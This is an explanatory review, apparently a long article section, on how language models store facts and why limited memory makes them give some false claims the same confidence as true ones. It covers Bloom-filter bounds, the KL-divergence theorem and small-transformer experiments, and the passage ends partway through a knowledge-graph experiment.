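# Compressed generalization and a model's ability to notice its own ignorance

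## What does it take for a model to notice that it does not know something?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). In the process it learns facts, such as who owns a company or where a writer was born, and it can often produce them on request. It also produces false claims just as fluently. A person who hears an unfamiliar name in a quiz can usually tell that nothing comes to mind. Researchers studying why language models make things up are still investigating whether the models have a comparable ability, and what a model would have to keep from its training to have it.

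Even recent models have large gaps in their knowledge. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports on a bank of long-tail facts, which rarely appear in text. Each model did not know between 67 and 93 percent of these facts in each language. Longer reasoning did little to help. For every model, at least 98.8 percent of the reasoning tokens used on unknown facts came before a wrong answer.

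### Ten people, four cities, four languages

An atomic fact is one that nobody can work out from other facts or rules, such as a stranger's birthday. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, use the term "random facts" for roughly the same thing: facts that a model cannot infer unless they were in its training data. A rule is a regularity that covers many cases. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, use family relationships as an example. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, it follows that Carol is Alice's grandmother, so no text has to state it.

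Most of what follows depends on how a store of facts behaves when it contains some of each. Take ten people:

| Person | City | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lima | Spanish |
| Ben | Paris | French |
| Chloe | Paris | French |
| Dario | Lima | Spanish |
| Emi | Osaka | Japanese |
| Farid | Cairo | Arabic |
| Gita | Paris | French |
| Hana | Osaka | Japanese |
| Ivo | Lima | Spanish |
| Jun | Cairo | Arabic |

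The simplest way to store this is the table itself. Someone who looks up Nadia, who is not among the ten, finds no row and can stop there. Each cell is one choice among four, which takes two bits, so two cells per person come to 40 bits, leaving the names aside. But each city always goes with the same language here, so a shorter store can keep the ten cities (20 bits) and replace the language column with the rule "city gives language", which needs four lines of two bits each. The total falls to 28 bits. For a thousand people, the table would take 4,000 bits and the shorter store 2,008.

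*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes training a language model as lossy compression. Lossy compression stores data in fewer bits by keeping shared structure and dropping some detail, which cannot be recovered.

The rule also answers questions that the table could not. Suppose an eleventh person, Kim, lives in Paris. The rule gives French as Kim's language. If Kim grew up there, the answer is right, and the store has generalized to a case absent from its data. If Kim arrived last week from Seoul, the rule still gives French, which may well be wrong. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, fine-tuned five open models on similar material. The models could infer from other residents' cities and languages that a newcomer, Raul, speaks French. When the training sentences paired people's homes with programming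 languages, which have no causal link, the same mechanism led the models to infer that Raul codes in Java.

The compressed store loses the record of which people's languages the training text gave. Suppose the text never gave Ivo's language. The table would have a blank cell in his row, but the compressed store returns Spanish for him just as it does for Ana. Nadia's case is different because she is missing from the compressed store's list of people and their cities, so a strict lookup would fail before the rule was applied. The rule therefore hides Ivo's blank cell, but it hides Nadia's absence only if the step from person to city also returns something for everybody.

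Memorization means retaining a particular item from the training data. Zucchet and colleagues distinguish between knowing a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and remembering one exact sentence that states it. Xu and colleagues similarly separate a model's rules and atomic facts from any record it holds of which facts happened to appear in its training set, which they call excess memorization. For example, storing Ana's city is atomic-fact memory, while storing that the text mentioned Ana's language and never Ivo's is excess memorization, because it adds nothing about the world.

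### Scoring the answers

One can grade such a store by turning every possible entry in the language column into a claim, such as "Ana speaks Arabic" or "Ana speaks French". Ten people and four languages make 40 claims, 10 true and 30 false. The model gives each claim a confidence score and accepts those above some threshold. Recall is the share of true, learned facts that it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of false or never-learned claims that it accepts. A model that accepts 9 of the true claims and 3 of the false ones has a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent, but a quarter of the claims it accepts are wrong. The problem is much worse for birthdays, because there are 364 false dates for each true one.

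A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as confidently as a fact. Confidence is part of the definition because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a language model gives every candidate token some probability, so giving a falsehood a low probability is ordinary prediction error.

Abstention means declining to answer, for instance with "I don't know". Guo and Li describe ideal abstention as a membership test. Under what they call a closed-world assumption, every claim outside the learned set is treated as false, so the model only has to decide whether a claim is in the set. They also prove that passing this test requires memory for each fact stored. A stricter threshold does not remove this requirement, since it lowers false positives by refusing more true facts as well.

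A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and it can be calibrated even if it has learned nothing about any individual. Of the ten people, three speak French, three Spanish, two Japanese and two Arabic. A model that gave those probabilities for every person would be right as often as its confidence implied. Zucchet and colleagues use a model like this, which has learned only the overall distribution, as their baseline for no knowledge.

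Papers differ on how well calibrated real models are, probably because they measure different kinds of confidence. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes the token probabilities of pretrained models as remarkably well calibrated. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) says that even leading models express poorly calibrated confidence.

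### How a transformer recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. Each token of the prompt has a vector (a list of numbers) that every layer updates. Within a layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward network then processes each vector separately.

When a model processes the prompt "Ana Torres speaks fluent", attention in the early layers gathers the pieces of the name at its last token, "Torres". Feed-forward layers then add whatever the weights associate with Ana Torres at that position, such as Lima, Spanish and perhaps a profession. Information from "speaks" travels to the end of the prompt, where attention in later layers uses it to pick out the language from the information stored at "Torres".

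Much of the evidence for this outline comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which tested two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. Blocking the final position from attending to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking its attention to the remaining words lowered the probability by 35 to 45 percent. This effect occurred at earlier layers, which fits the order of the steps. The experiments used only questions that the models answered correctly, about 1,200 for each model, so the outline describes successful recall and does not show what the same machinery does when the fact is absent.

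*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still calls something close to this the canonical picture, but other studies complicate the details. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) traced single facts through LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and found that recall used several layers, often non-adjacent, and that most facts had at least one backup route. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) locates factual associations mainly in the early feed-forward layers of GPT-type models and more in attention in Qwen models.

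*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) presents a sharper challenge. In its small trained transformers, the embeddings (the vectors with which each name enters the network) held the facts, and the feed-forward part only selected the attribute that the question asked for. The feed-forward part still worked when the researchers froze it and supplied suitable embeddings for an entirely new set of facts. In such a model, the feed-forward part is a rule that reads out the "language" portion of any vector it receives, whether or not training put a language there.

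### Why something always comes back

In an ordinary database a query matches a key or it fails. The store inside a transformer is softer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write a feed-forward layer's output as

$$y = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i + b$$

where $x$ is the vector at the current position, each key $k_i$ is a pattern, each value $v_i$ pushes the prediction towards certain tokens, and $b$ is a constant. ReLU turns negative matches into zero. The better $x$ fits a key, the more of that key's value enters the sum. In the 16-layer model they studied, a typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's 4,096 slots. In at least 68 percent of cases or so, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every single slot in it.

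When the model looks up Nadia in this store, her name partly matches some keys because it shares letters, sounds and a likely region with names the model learned, so the lookup returns a blend of their values. The formula has no "not found" output. The sum could be unusually weak when no key matches well, and that would be a clue that the name is unknown, but only if later layers used it.

The last step of the network makes such a clue harder to see. The softmax function, $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, turns each token's score $z_j$ into a positive probability, and the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the four languages are the only candidates, with scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0. The highest-scoring language gets 71 percent. It would also get 71 percent if the scores were 12, 10, 10 and 10, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If the overall level of the scores reflected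 the strength of the evidence, that information is lost from the output.

A model can still abstain, because the opening words of "I don't know" are tokens too and can receive the largest share of the probability. But they are scored like any other candidate answer, so something in the network must raise their score when a fact is missing and leave it low otherwise.

### Which gap?

In "the model has not seen this", "this" can mean a text, an entity or a fact, and evidence about one often does not apply to the others.

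At the level of text, a gap is a passage that was absent from training, but such gaps are a poor guide to what a model knows. A model trained on "Ana's home is Lima" can answer a question about where Ana lives even if it has never seen that wording, which is why Zucchet and colleagues test on new wordings. A model may also have trained on a passage once and retained nothing from it.

At the entity level, the whole person or thing is unfamiliar to the model, as Nadia is. Cheang and colleagues give the example prompt "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", which a model may complete with "Portland" even though it has no information about her.

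At the fact level, the model is familiar with the entity, but a particular fact is missing or wrong. The researchers' example is Barack Obama, whom a model may place in Chicago when asked where he was born. The association with Chicago is real (he lived and worked there), and it produces a wrong answer in the same way that other associations produce right ones. Detection methods were much better at separating errors like the Brenda Johnston one from correct answers than they were with errors like the Obama one. On LLaMA-3-8B, the AUROC was roughly 0.86 to 0.93 for the first kind and 0.48 to 0.69 for the second, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers sorted errors by whether blocking attention to the name changed the answer much, so their two groups match the entity and fact levels only loosely; even for the most popular subjects, 34 percent of answers were errors with little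 reliance on the name. Still, a model can recognize someone without having the right fact about them. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Polish model had an internal signal that separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, yet a strict grader did not pass its answers on any of the 42 famous ones.

### Not learned, or not knowable

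A model can also be unsure because there is no single answer. Ahdritz and colleagues illustrate this with Sweden's Lake Vänern. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one continuation, so doubt about the next word reflects missing knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. "Vänern is" could continue in many ways, and more training would not narrow them to one, so doubt here is aleatoric uncertainty. A flat set of output probabilities looks the same in both cases.

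*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, similarly divides questions into those whose answers people know but a given model lacks and those whose answers nobody knows. The question of Nadia's language is of the first kind, and the question of what language Ana's granddaughter will speak in 2080 is of the second. "I don't know" is a good reply to both, for different reasons. The survey also describes facts that a model holds but produces only under some phrasings, so a wrong answer need not mean that the model lacks the fact. A fact can be missing because the training text never contained it or because the model was trained on it but compression discarded it. In the second case, a record that the model had been trained on the fact would be misleading, because it would suggest that the model still holds it.

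Telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart in ordinary text requires a proxy for the truth, and Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model. Where a small model was unsure and the large one was confident, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. Small classifiers could predict the large model's confidence from the small model's activations, with an area under the curve above 0.9. However, when the large model doesn't know something either, the method treats it as unknowable. This may not matter much for common knowledge, but it probably does for rare facts. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* found that the sets of facts unknown to different model families overlap heavily (a Jaccard similarity of 0.75 to 0.91, where 1 means identical sets), and that larger models within a family still don't know most rare facts.

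### The thesis

The toy example suggests that real models lose the ability to notice their own ignorance when they compress their training data into rules, because noticing depends on a record of particular facts and the rules make that record unnecessary. These two claims need separate evidence.

One answer is that detecting a gap requires instance-level traces, meaning information in the model that depends on having met one particular fact, entity or text. For atomic facts, some version of this is almost unavoidable. Xu and colleagues note that if a model's confidence scores are distributed identically over learned facts and never-learned claims, every threshold accepts both at the same rate, so recall can rise only as fast as the false positive rate. It is still unclear what kind of trace is enough. A sense that Ana is familiar is one kind. A model relying on familiarity would notice that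 it doesn't know Nadia, but it would miss the blank in Ivo's row.

The other claim is that learning rules removes the traces. One reason to expect this is that training favours structure that many examples share, because such structure receives more frequent and more consistent updates than any single fact does, as the overview *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains. But the overview also collects cases of networks that memorize exceptions alongside the general pattern, and sometimes generalize better for having done so. In the toy store, too, the rule emptied the language column but left the list of people intact. Xu and colleagues derive limits on what a fixed amount of information can support, but they state that these limits do not determine how training divides a model's capacity between rules and facts. Detection may need traces while rule learning mostly leaves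 them in place, in which case the false confidence of large models would need another explanation.

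## How much memory does it cost to reject a fact that was never learned?

If a model needs traces of particular facts to notice a gap in its knowledge, those traces take up memory. In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Guo and Li prove that, for atomic facts, rejecting false claims at a given rate takes a minimum number of bits per fact, whatever the model's design. They also prove that a model with too few bits minimizes the usual training loss by assigning some false claims exactly the same confidence as the facts.

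### The model as a membership test

Guo and Li start with a universe of $u$ plausible claims, such as every pairing of a person with a date of birth. A random $n$ of these claims are facts. Training turns the facts into a memory state $W$, which in a language model is the weights. The model then receives one claim at a time and uses only $W$ and that claim to rate its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the claim is a fact.

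The memory budget is the mutual information between the weights $W$ and the set of facts, which is the number of bits by which knowing $W$ reduces uncertainty about which claims are facts. It can be far smaller than the file that holds the weights, because the weights also encode grammar, rules and much else.

Under the closed-world assumption, a model doesn't have to guess at facts missing from its training data, which is why models hallucinate in Kalai and colleagues' account. Guo and Li contrast that account with their own, in which a model with enough memory could answer perfectly. But the assumption doesn't suit facts that can be inferred from rules. If a model infers that Kim speaks French because Kim lives in Paris, the inference counts as a false positive even if it is true. The results therefore apply to atomic facts such as birthdays, phone numbers and serial numbers.

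### Bloom filters

Computer scientists have studied this task since 1970, when Burton Bloom described what is now called a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions each map an item to an arbitrary but repeatable position in the row. To add an item, a program sets the bits at its positions to 1. To test an item, the program checks those bits and accepts the item only if they are all 1.

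An item in the set always passes, but an item outside it passes only if other items happen to have set all of its bits. About half of the bits are 1 in a well-tuned filter, so with seven hash functions an item outside the set passes about once in $2^7 = 128$ tries.

The memory the filter needs per item depends on the false-positive rate $\varepsilon$ and not on the item's length, because the filter never stores the items themselves. *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership* (Dietzfelbinger and Pagh, 2008) recounts that a Bloom filter needs about $1.44 \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per item, and that no method can use fewer than $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ when the universe is much larger than the set. For a rate of 1 percent, that is 9.6 bits for the Bloom filter and 6.6 bits for the best possible method.

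Dietzfelbinger and Pagh also describe an easier task, retrieval, in which a store must return the right value for every item in the set but may return anything for other items. Their example is a store that separates girls' names from boys' names in a given collection. It needs little more than one bit per name because it does not record which names the collection contains. It still returns "girl" or "boy" for a string that is not a name.

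Rejecting items that were never stored takes extra memory. Each entry grows by $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of unstored items the program wrongly accepts. These bits hold a short fingerprint of the item, and the program rejects any query whose fingerprint does not match. For birthdays, the date takes $\log_2 365 \approx 8.5$ bits per person, and rejecting 99 percent of the people who were never stored takes another 6.6.

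A model can need more memory to reject facts it never learned than to store the answers it did learn. In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) derive a limit on how well a model with finite memory can recall answers. To favour the model, they don't count the memory needed to record which questions it has seen. In one of their cases, the model has seen 50 of 5,000 possible questions, each with ten possible answers. The 50 answers take 166 bits. By their formula, an exact record of which 50 questions those were would take about 400 bits, though a model that always answers doesn't need that record.

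### The theorem

A Bloom filter returns yes or no and never rejects an item in its set, whereas a language model has degrees of confidence and forgets things. To cover this, Guo and Li compare two distributions: $P$, the scores that the model gives to facts, and $Q$, the scores that it gives to non-facts. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

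The ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$ is how many times as often facts receive the score $x$ as non-facts do. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over the facts. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and infinite when facts receive some score that non-facts never receive.

The theorem sets one limit on the average error for facts and another for non-facts. The minimum memory per fact, in bits, is the smallest KL divergence between any pair of distributions within those limits, and some model attains it. The bound and its attainability both hold in the limit of many facts in a vastly larger universe.

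The number can be derived from a long catalogue of random filters, each of which accepts an arbitrary 1 percent of all claims. Any one filter accepts a given fact with probability 1/100 and all $n$ facts with probability $(1/100)^n$, so finding one that accepts every fact requires searching roughly $100^n$ filters. Only that filter's position in the catalogue needs to be stored, which takes $n \log_2 100$ bits, or 6.6 bits per fact. Guo and Li prove that the bound is attainable for yes-or-no decisions with a similar construction that uses random linear equations in place of the catalogue, but they note that it is too inefficient for practical use.

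The proof that no model can do better uses the principle that processing cannot create information, so the scores hold no more information about the set of facts than the weights do. When facts are rare, almost every score in the universe belongs to a non-fact, so $Q$ is the distribution one would expect a claim's score to follow by default. The KL divergence is the information needed to distinguish each fact's score from that default.

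For a model that accepts or rejects, with recall $r$ and false-positive rate $\varepsilon$, the sum has two terms:

$$r \log_2 \frac{r}{\varepsilon} + (1-r)\log_2\frac{1-r}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With perfect recall this shrinks to $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, the old bound for filters. The formula gives these minimum costs in bits per fact:

| False-positive rate | Recall 100% | Recall 90% | Recall 50% |
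|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 8.5 | 4.0 |

### Birthdays and strangers

A model with a false-positive rate of 1 percent accepts an average of 3.6 wrong birthdays per person in addition to the right one, because each person has 364 wrong birthdays. To average fewer than one, the model needs a rate below 1 in 364, which requires 8.5 bits of memory per person, about as much as storing the date outright.

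Abstaining is harder when someone asks for a stranger's birthday, because the model has to reject all 365 dates. If its errors are independent, a model with a false-positive rate of 1 percent abstains on fewer than 3 percent of strangers, and a model with a rate of 0.1 percent abstains on 69 percent. Abstaining on 99 percent of strangers requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 36,000, or 15.1 bits per fact. This matches the sum of the 8.5 bits for the date and the 6.6 bits for the fingerprint.

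### When the facts are not random

The bound assumes that nothing about a claim hints at whether it is true. Database researchers have studied cases where something does. Learned Bloom filters put a small machine learning model in front of an ordinary filter. The model accepts items that look like members of the set, and the ordinary filter stores only the members the model missed.

*The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2017) reports a test on 1.7 million phishing addresses. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, an ordinary Bloom filter used 2.04 megabytes and the learned version used 1.31, even though its model missed 55 percent of the phishing addresses. The learned version therefore used 6.2 bits per address, slightly below the 6.6 that a random set would require. *Partitioned Learned Bloom Filter* (2020) describes such filters as a way to beat the theoretical bounds. In the 2017 test,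 the memory saving shrank to 15 percent at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

The learned filter's advantage also depended on which wrong items it had to reject. It saved 60 percent of the memory when these were random web addresses, but 21 percent when they were legitimate addresses that someone might mistake for phishing pages. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures* (2018) explains that an ordinary filter's guarantee holds for any data, while a learned filter's performance depends on the stored set and the queries people make.

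Similarly, a language model needs little memory to reject the claim that someone was born on the 31st of February. But that kind of check doesn't rule out claims that people would believe, so the random-fact bound is probably a better estimate of the memory needed to reject those.

### One score for facts and for some falsehoods

So far the model has either accepted or rejected each claim. Guo and Li also ask how a model should score claims if it outputs probabilities and is trained with log loss, the standard objective. If the model gives a claim the score $x$, its loss is $-\ln x$ when the claim is a fact and $-\ln(1-x)$ when it is not. Log loss heavily penalizes confident errors, so one might expect a model with too little memory to give middling scores to claims it is unsure of.

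The optimum looks quite different. Every fact receives the same score, $x^*$. A fraction $q$ of the non-facts receives exactly $x^*$ too, and all the other non-facts receive 0. Facts only ever get the score $x^*$, which non-facts get with probability $q$, so the KL divergence has a single term, $\log_2(1/q)$. With $b$ bits per fact, then,

$$q = 2^{-b}$$

The derivation first rules out an infinite KL divergence, which would need infinite memory, so any score that facts receive must also go to some non-facts. For a fixed non-fact distribution, the fact distribution that needs the least memory is the non-fact distribution reweighted in proportion to $x^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a constant that turns out to be greater than 1. This reweighting favours high scores and gives no weight to a score of 0. The last step is to choose the non-fact distribution, which should occupy only the scores that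 minimize a certain function. Between 0 and 1, these scores are 0 and $x^*$. The reweighting rules out 0 for the facts, so they all score $x^*$.

With a budget of 3 bits per fact, $q$ is 1/8, and for each person about 45 of the 364 wrong dates get the same score as the right one. If training weighs the average loss on facts and the average loss on non-facts equally, the best shared score is $1/(1+q) = 8/9$, or 89 percent. The two losses then add up to 0.39.

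A model could instead use the same memory to remember half of the facts well and hedge on the other half. Giving a forgotten fact a score of 0 would make the loss infinite, and the model can't tell forgotten facts from non-facts, so it has to give nearly everything else in the universe a score of about one third. Its losses add up to about 1.0. Under log loss, being a little wrong about almost every claim adds up to more loss than being very wrong about one false claim in eight.

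The memory budget determines how many false claims share a score with the facts, but the score itself also depends on the weighting. If facts carry $w$ times the weight of non-facts, the best score is $w/(w+q)$. A model trained on birthday claims in their natural proportions, one true to 364 false, would have $w = 1/364$. With 3 bits, it would give the right date and the 45 false dates that look like facts a score of about 2 percent each. Guo and Li describe the shared score as high confidence, which is accurate when training requires high scores for facts.

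### Why a stricter threshold does not help

In the 3-bit model, a threshold below 89 percent accepts every fact and an eighth of the non-facts, while a threshold above 89 percent rejects everything. No threshold can separate the facts from those non-facts, because they all have the same score.

After training, the model could accept a random half of the claims that score 89 percent. Recall would fall to 50 percent and the false-positive rate from 12.5 to about 6 percent, so the proportion of wrong claims among those accepted would stay the same. A model trained from the start for 50 percent recall, and free to choose which facts to drop, could have done much better with the same 3 bits, lowering its false-positive rate to about 0.4 percent. Both the table's formula and Xu and colleagues' version of the bound give this figure.

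Real models are not exactly optimal, so their scores are more spread out and a threshold does trade some recall for fewer errors. But the limit still applies to them. Guo and Li point out that any procedure that ends in a yes or a no is a filter with some recall and some false-positive rate, whether it starts from a calibrated probability or a chain of self-checks. The memory formula limits that pair of rates, so a better threshold can move the model along the trade-off but not past it. Looking facts up in an outside source avoids the limit because the model's own memory is no longer the constraint.

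Xu and colleagues note that a model's scores can hold less information about the facts than its weights do. A different way of reading the same weights might therefore separate facts from non-facts better than the model's stated confidence does, but only up to the bound for the model's memory budget.

### The price of never being wrong

At full recall, halving the false-positive rate takes one more bit per fact, and no finite number of halvings brings the rate to zero. Accepting fewer facts doesn't help, because in the limit of an infinitely large universe, the KL divergence is infinite for any model that accepts some facts and no non-facts. A Bloom filter's only errors are accepting non-facts, and Guo and Li conclude that there is no reverse Bloom filter whose only errors are rejecting facts.

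This depends on the universe being infinitely larger than the set. *ChainedFilter* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact memory needed per true claim in a finite universe with $\lambda$ false claims for each true one, assuming perfect recall and randomly chosen facts. For birthdays, $\lambda$ is 364, and the formula gives 6.5 bits for a false-positive rate of 1 percent, 8.8 bits for 0.1 percent and just under 10 bits for no false positives. A store that also uses the rule that everybody has exactly one birthday needs only the 8.5 bits that specify the date.

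Rejecting every wrong birthday for a fixed list of people therefore takes a modest amount of memory. Perfect rejection takes much more when the set of possible claims is open-ended, as when it includes every name that somebody might type. Each time the number of false claims per fact doubles, perfect rejection takes about one more bit per fact. For 15,145 facts among all possible strings of 15 letters, it takes about 58 bits per fact.

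### Small transformers on random strings

Guo and Li trained networks on that set, using 15,145 random strings of 15 letters as the facts. Their models were two-layer transformers with 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters, so the smallest had a little over half a parameter per fact. Each training step used all of the facts and an equal number of fresh random strings, with labels, and minimized log loss. Training ran for 30,000 rounds, until the losses settled.

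Most non-facts scored near 0, but in every setting a visible tail of them scored as high as the facts. The researchers computed the smallest KL divergence possible for the losses each model achieved. The KL divergence between the model's actual score distributions was about 12 percent higher. The fit was worst when facts carried little weight in the loss. Both distributions then spread out instead of collapsing to single points, which the researchers attributed to the architecture and the function that produces the final score.

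The researchers varied the weight on facts from 0.25 to 8. With memory held fixed, this should in theory change only the height of the shared score, but it changed the memory too. In one pair of runs, raising the weight from 1 to 4 lowered the minimum information implied by the losses from 1.61 to 1.31 bits per fact, which by $q = 2^{-b}$ raises the share of non-facts that score like facts from about 33 to 40 percent. When most of the reward comes from accepting facts, training does less to teach the model what to reject. Guo and Li advise putting more emphasis on rejecting non-facts during training.

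They also checked how rare facts have to be for the theory to work. With facts making up 0.3 or 3 percent of the universe and equal weights, the models were 12 percent above the minimum. At 30 percent they were 40 percent above it, although the shape of the score distributions stayed much the same. (The paper also gives 0.3 percent as the density in the main experiment, which cannot be right for a universe of $26^{15}$ strings.)

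### A pretrained model on serial numbers

The other experiments used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with 2 billion parameters. Guo and Li trained it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small added set called an adapter, here with about 104,000 or 209,000 parameters. The model had to learn 10,000 facts, either random 13-digit numbers or real book ISBNs. Twelve runs with different weights and adapter sizes came out 14 to 22 percent above the theoretical minimum.

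One of the ISBN runs comes close to the worked example. Its score distributions differed by 3.44 bits per fact. After subtracting the average overhead of 18 percent, the minimum for its losses is about 2.9 bits per fact, so the model gave roughly one false ISBN in eight a score like that of a real one from its list.

The runs on ISBNs and on random numbers showed the same overhead, and Guo and Li infer that knowledge from pretraining sped up learning without changing the trade-off. Their design made this result likely, because they gave the false ISBNs genuine four-digit prefixes and valid check digits, which removed most of the regularities that could have exposed a fake. Lookalikes also removed much of the learned filter's advantage in the phishing test. The experiment supports the bound for well-made fakes but does not show how much prior knowledge helps against careless ones.

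All of these models learned from labelled true and false claims, with the loss that the theorem assumes. An ordinary language model learns to predict text and rarely sees a false claim marked as false, so its training doesn't push it directly towards the optimum. The minimum memory requirement still applies, because it holds for any model. The prediction that its errors will come from giving facts and some falsehoods the same score is less certain, because it describes only models that use their memory nearly as well as possible. The evidence for that comes from small networks and small adapters, all trained from a single random seed.

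The theorem also takes the number of bits per fact as given. The number of parameters does not reliably predict it, since the LoRA adapters held roughly a tenth as much per trainable parameter as the small transformers did. Guo and Li argue that in a large model, rare facts get only the memory not used for grammar and other regularities.

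## Does learning rules use up the memory that factual knowledge needs?

If rare facts get only the memory left over from grammar and other regularities, a model that learns more rules should be worse at rejecting false claims. Xu and colleagues examined this idea with a theorem and small transformers. In their theorem, rules and atomic facts share the same limited memory, so bits used for rules are not available for facts. But rules also save memory, because a model that has learned them doesn't have to store every fact that follows from them. Other experiments suggest that networks can often learn a rule and store its exceptions too.

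### What the weights retain

In Xu and colleagues' setting, a random selection from a pool of atomic claims is true. A set of rules, independent of that selection, turns the atomic facts into composite facts, as when two parent relationships make Carol Alice's grandmother. The training data are a random sample of all these facts. The information that the trained weights $W$ hold about the sample $S$ then splits exactly into three parts:

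$$I(W;S) = I(W;\Theta) + I(W;B\mid\Theta) + I(W;K\mid Z)$$

Here $\Theta$ stands for the rules, $B$ for the true atomic facts, $Z$ for the full list of facts, and $K$ for the choice of facts in the training sample. The terms measure rule learning, atomic-fact memory and excess memorization.

In the example of the ten people, the rule "city gives language" takes 8 bits and the cities take 20. Suppose the training text stated every person's city but only some people's languages. A record of whose languages it stated would be excess memorization and take up to 10 more bits, one per person.

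Only the 20 bits of atomic-fact memory help a model reject the claim that Ana lives in Cairo. The rule doesn't help, because it is the same wherever she lives. The record of the sample doesn't help either, because excess memorization is defined as what someone who already has the full list of true facts could still learn about the sample from the weights. A model could store the fact that its training text mentioned Ana's language and not Ivo's without storing where either of them lives. So it is imprecise to say that memorization protects a model against false claims.

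The record of the sample matters for telling whether the model read that Ivo speaks Spanish or inferred it. Without that record, a model could reject every false claim about cities and still be unable to tell which it had done.

The two kinds of memory are harder to separate for atomic facts. If the training sample omits some of these facts and the model knows Ana's city but not Ben's, someone who knows both cities can tell which of the two was in the sample.

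### One budget for rules and facts

Xu and colleagues subtract the costs of rule learning and excess memorization from the total budget and turn the remainder into a limit on false positives. For a model that accepts every true atomic fact, when true claims are rare among the candidates, the false-positive rate $\beta$ on atomic claims satisfies

$$\beta \ge \exp\left(-\frac{C - C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{gen}}}{n_1}\right)$$

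The total budget $C$ is an upper limit on the information the model holds about its training data, and $n_1$ is the number of atomic facts. $C_{\text{rule}}$ is the least information the model must hold to have learned the rules, and $C_{\text{gen}}$ is the least excess memorization that its behaviour implies. The formula measures information in nats. If information is measured in bits instead, the exponential becomes a power of two.

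A model with 100,000 bits for 10,000 atomic facts has 10 bits per fact, so its false-positive rate is at least $2^{-10}$, or 1 in 1,024. If rules take 40,000 of those bits, 6 bits per fact remain and the floor rises to 1 in 64. For birthdays, the effect looks like this:

| Bits used by rules | Bits left per fact | Lowest false-positive rate | Wrong birthdays accepted per person |
|---|---|---|---|
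| 0 | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.4 |
| 40,000 | 6 | 1/64 | 5.7 |
| 70,000 | 3 | 1/8 | 45.5 |
| 90,000 | 1 | 1/2 | 182 |

The amount of memory the rules use depends on how many rule systems the model has to choose between. If there are $N_\Theta$ equally likely systems and someone could always identify the right one from the weights, the rules use $C_{\text{rule}} = \log_2 N_\Theta$ bits. If that identification may be wrong one time in ten, a requirement of 40,000 bits falls to about 36,000.

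$C_{\text{gen}}$ comes from the generalization gap, the difference between the model's average loss on training facts and on facts held out of training. A model that does much better on the facts it saw must hold some information about which facts those were. But the term grows with the square of the gap and is often small. Suppose there are 20,000 composite facts, half of them in the training sample, and losses run from 0 to 1. A gap of 0.1 then implies only about 72 bits of excess memorization. This is a minimum, so the model may hold far more, but in this example the rules add much more to the bound than $C_{\text{gen}}$ does.

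The bound also leaves out the memory that rules save. Suppose the 40,000 bits of rules imply 50,000 composite facts. A model without the rules would have to store each of those facts separately, which at 10 bits per fact would take 500,000 bits, five times the whole budget. Learning rules therefore uses extra memory only compared with a model that never has to answer questions about composite facts. For a model that does, learning the rules usually leaves the most room for atomic facts.

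### False positives in a small knowledge graph

To test whether trained models show this competition, Xu and colleagues built artificial knowledge graphs out of hubs. In the main graph, each complete hub has 64 incoming and 64 outgoing links, and each link is an atomic fact. Each pairing of an incoming link with an outgoing link yields a composite fact, so a complete hub has 4,096 of them. All hubs share the same 4,096 rules but have different entities, so a rule learned at one hub applies at the others.

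The training data always included all 24,704 atomic facts. The researchers varied the share of composite facts in the data from 25 to 95 percent. They trained transformers with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters to predict each fact as a sequence of three symbols: an entity, a relation and another entity.

They then set the acceptance threshold at the lowest score the model gave to any true fact, atomic or composite, so that recall was perfect. The false positives were the wrong completions of atomic facts that scored at or above this threshold.

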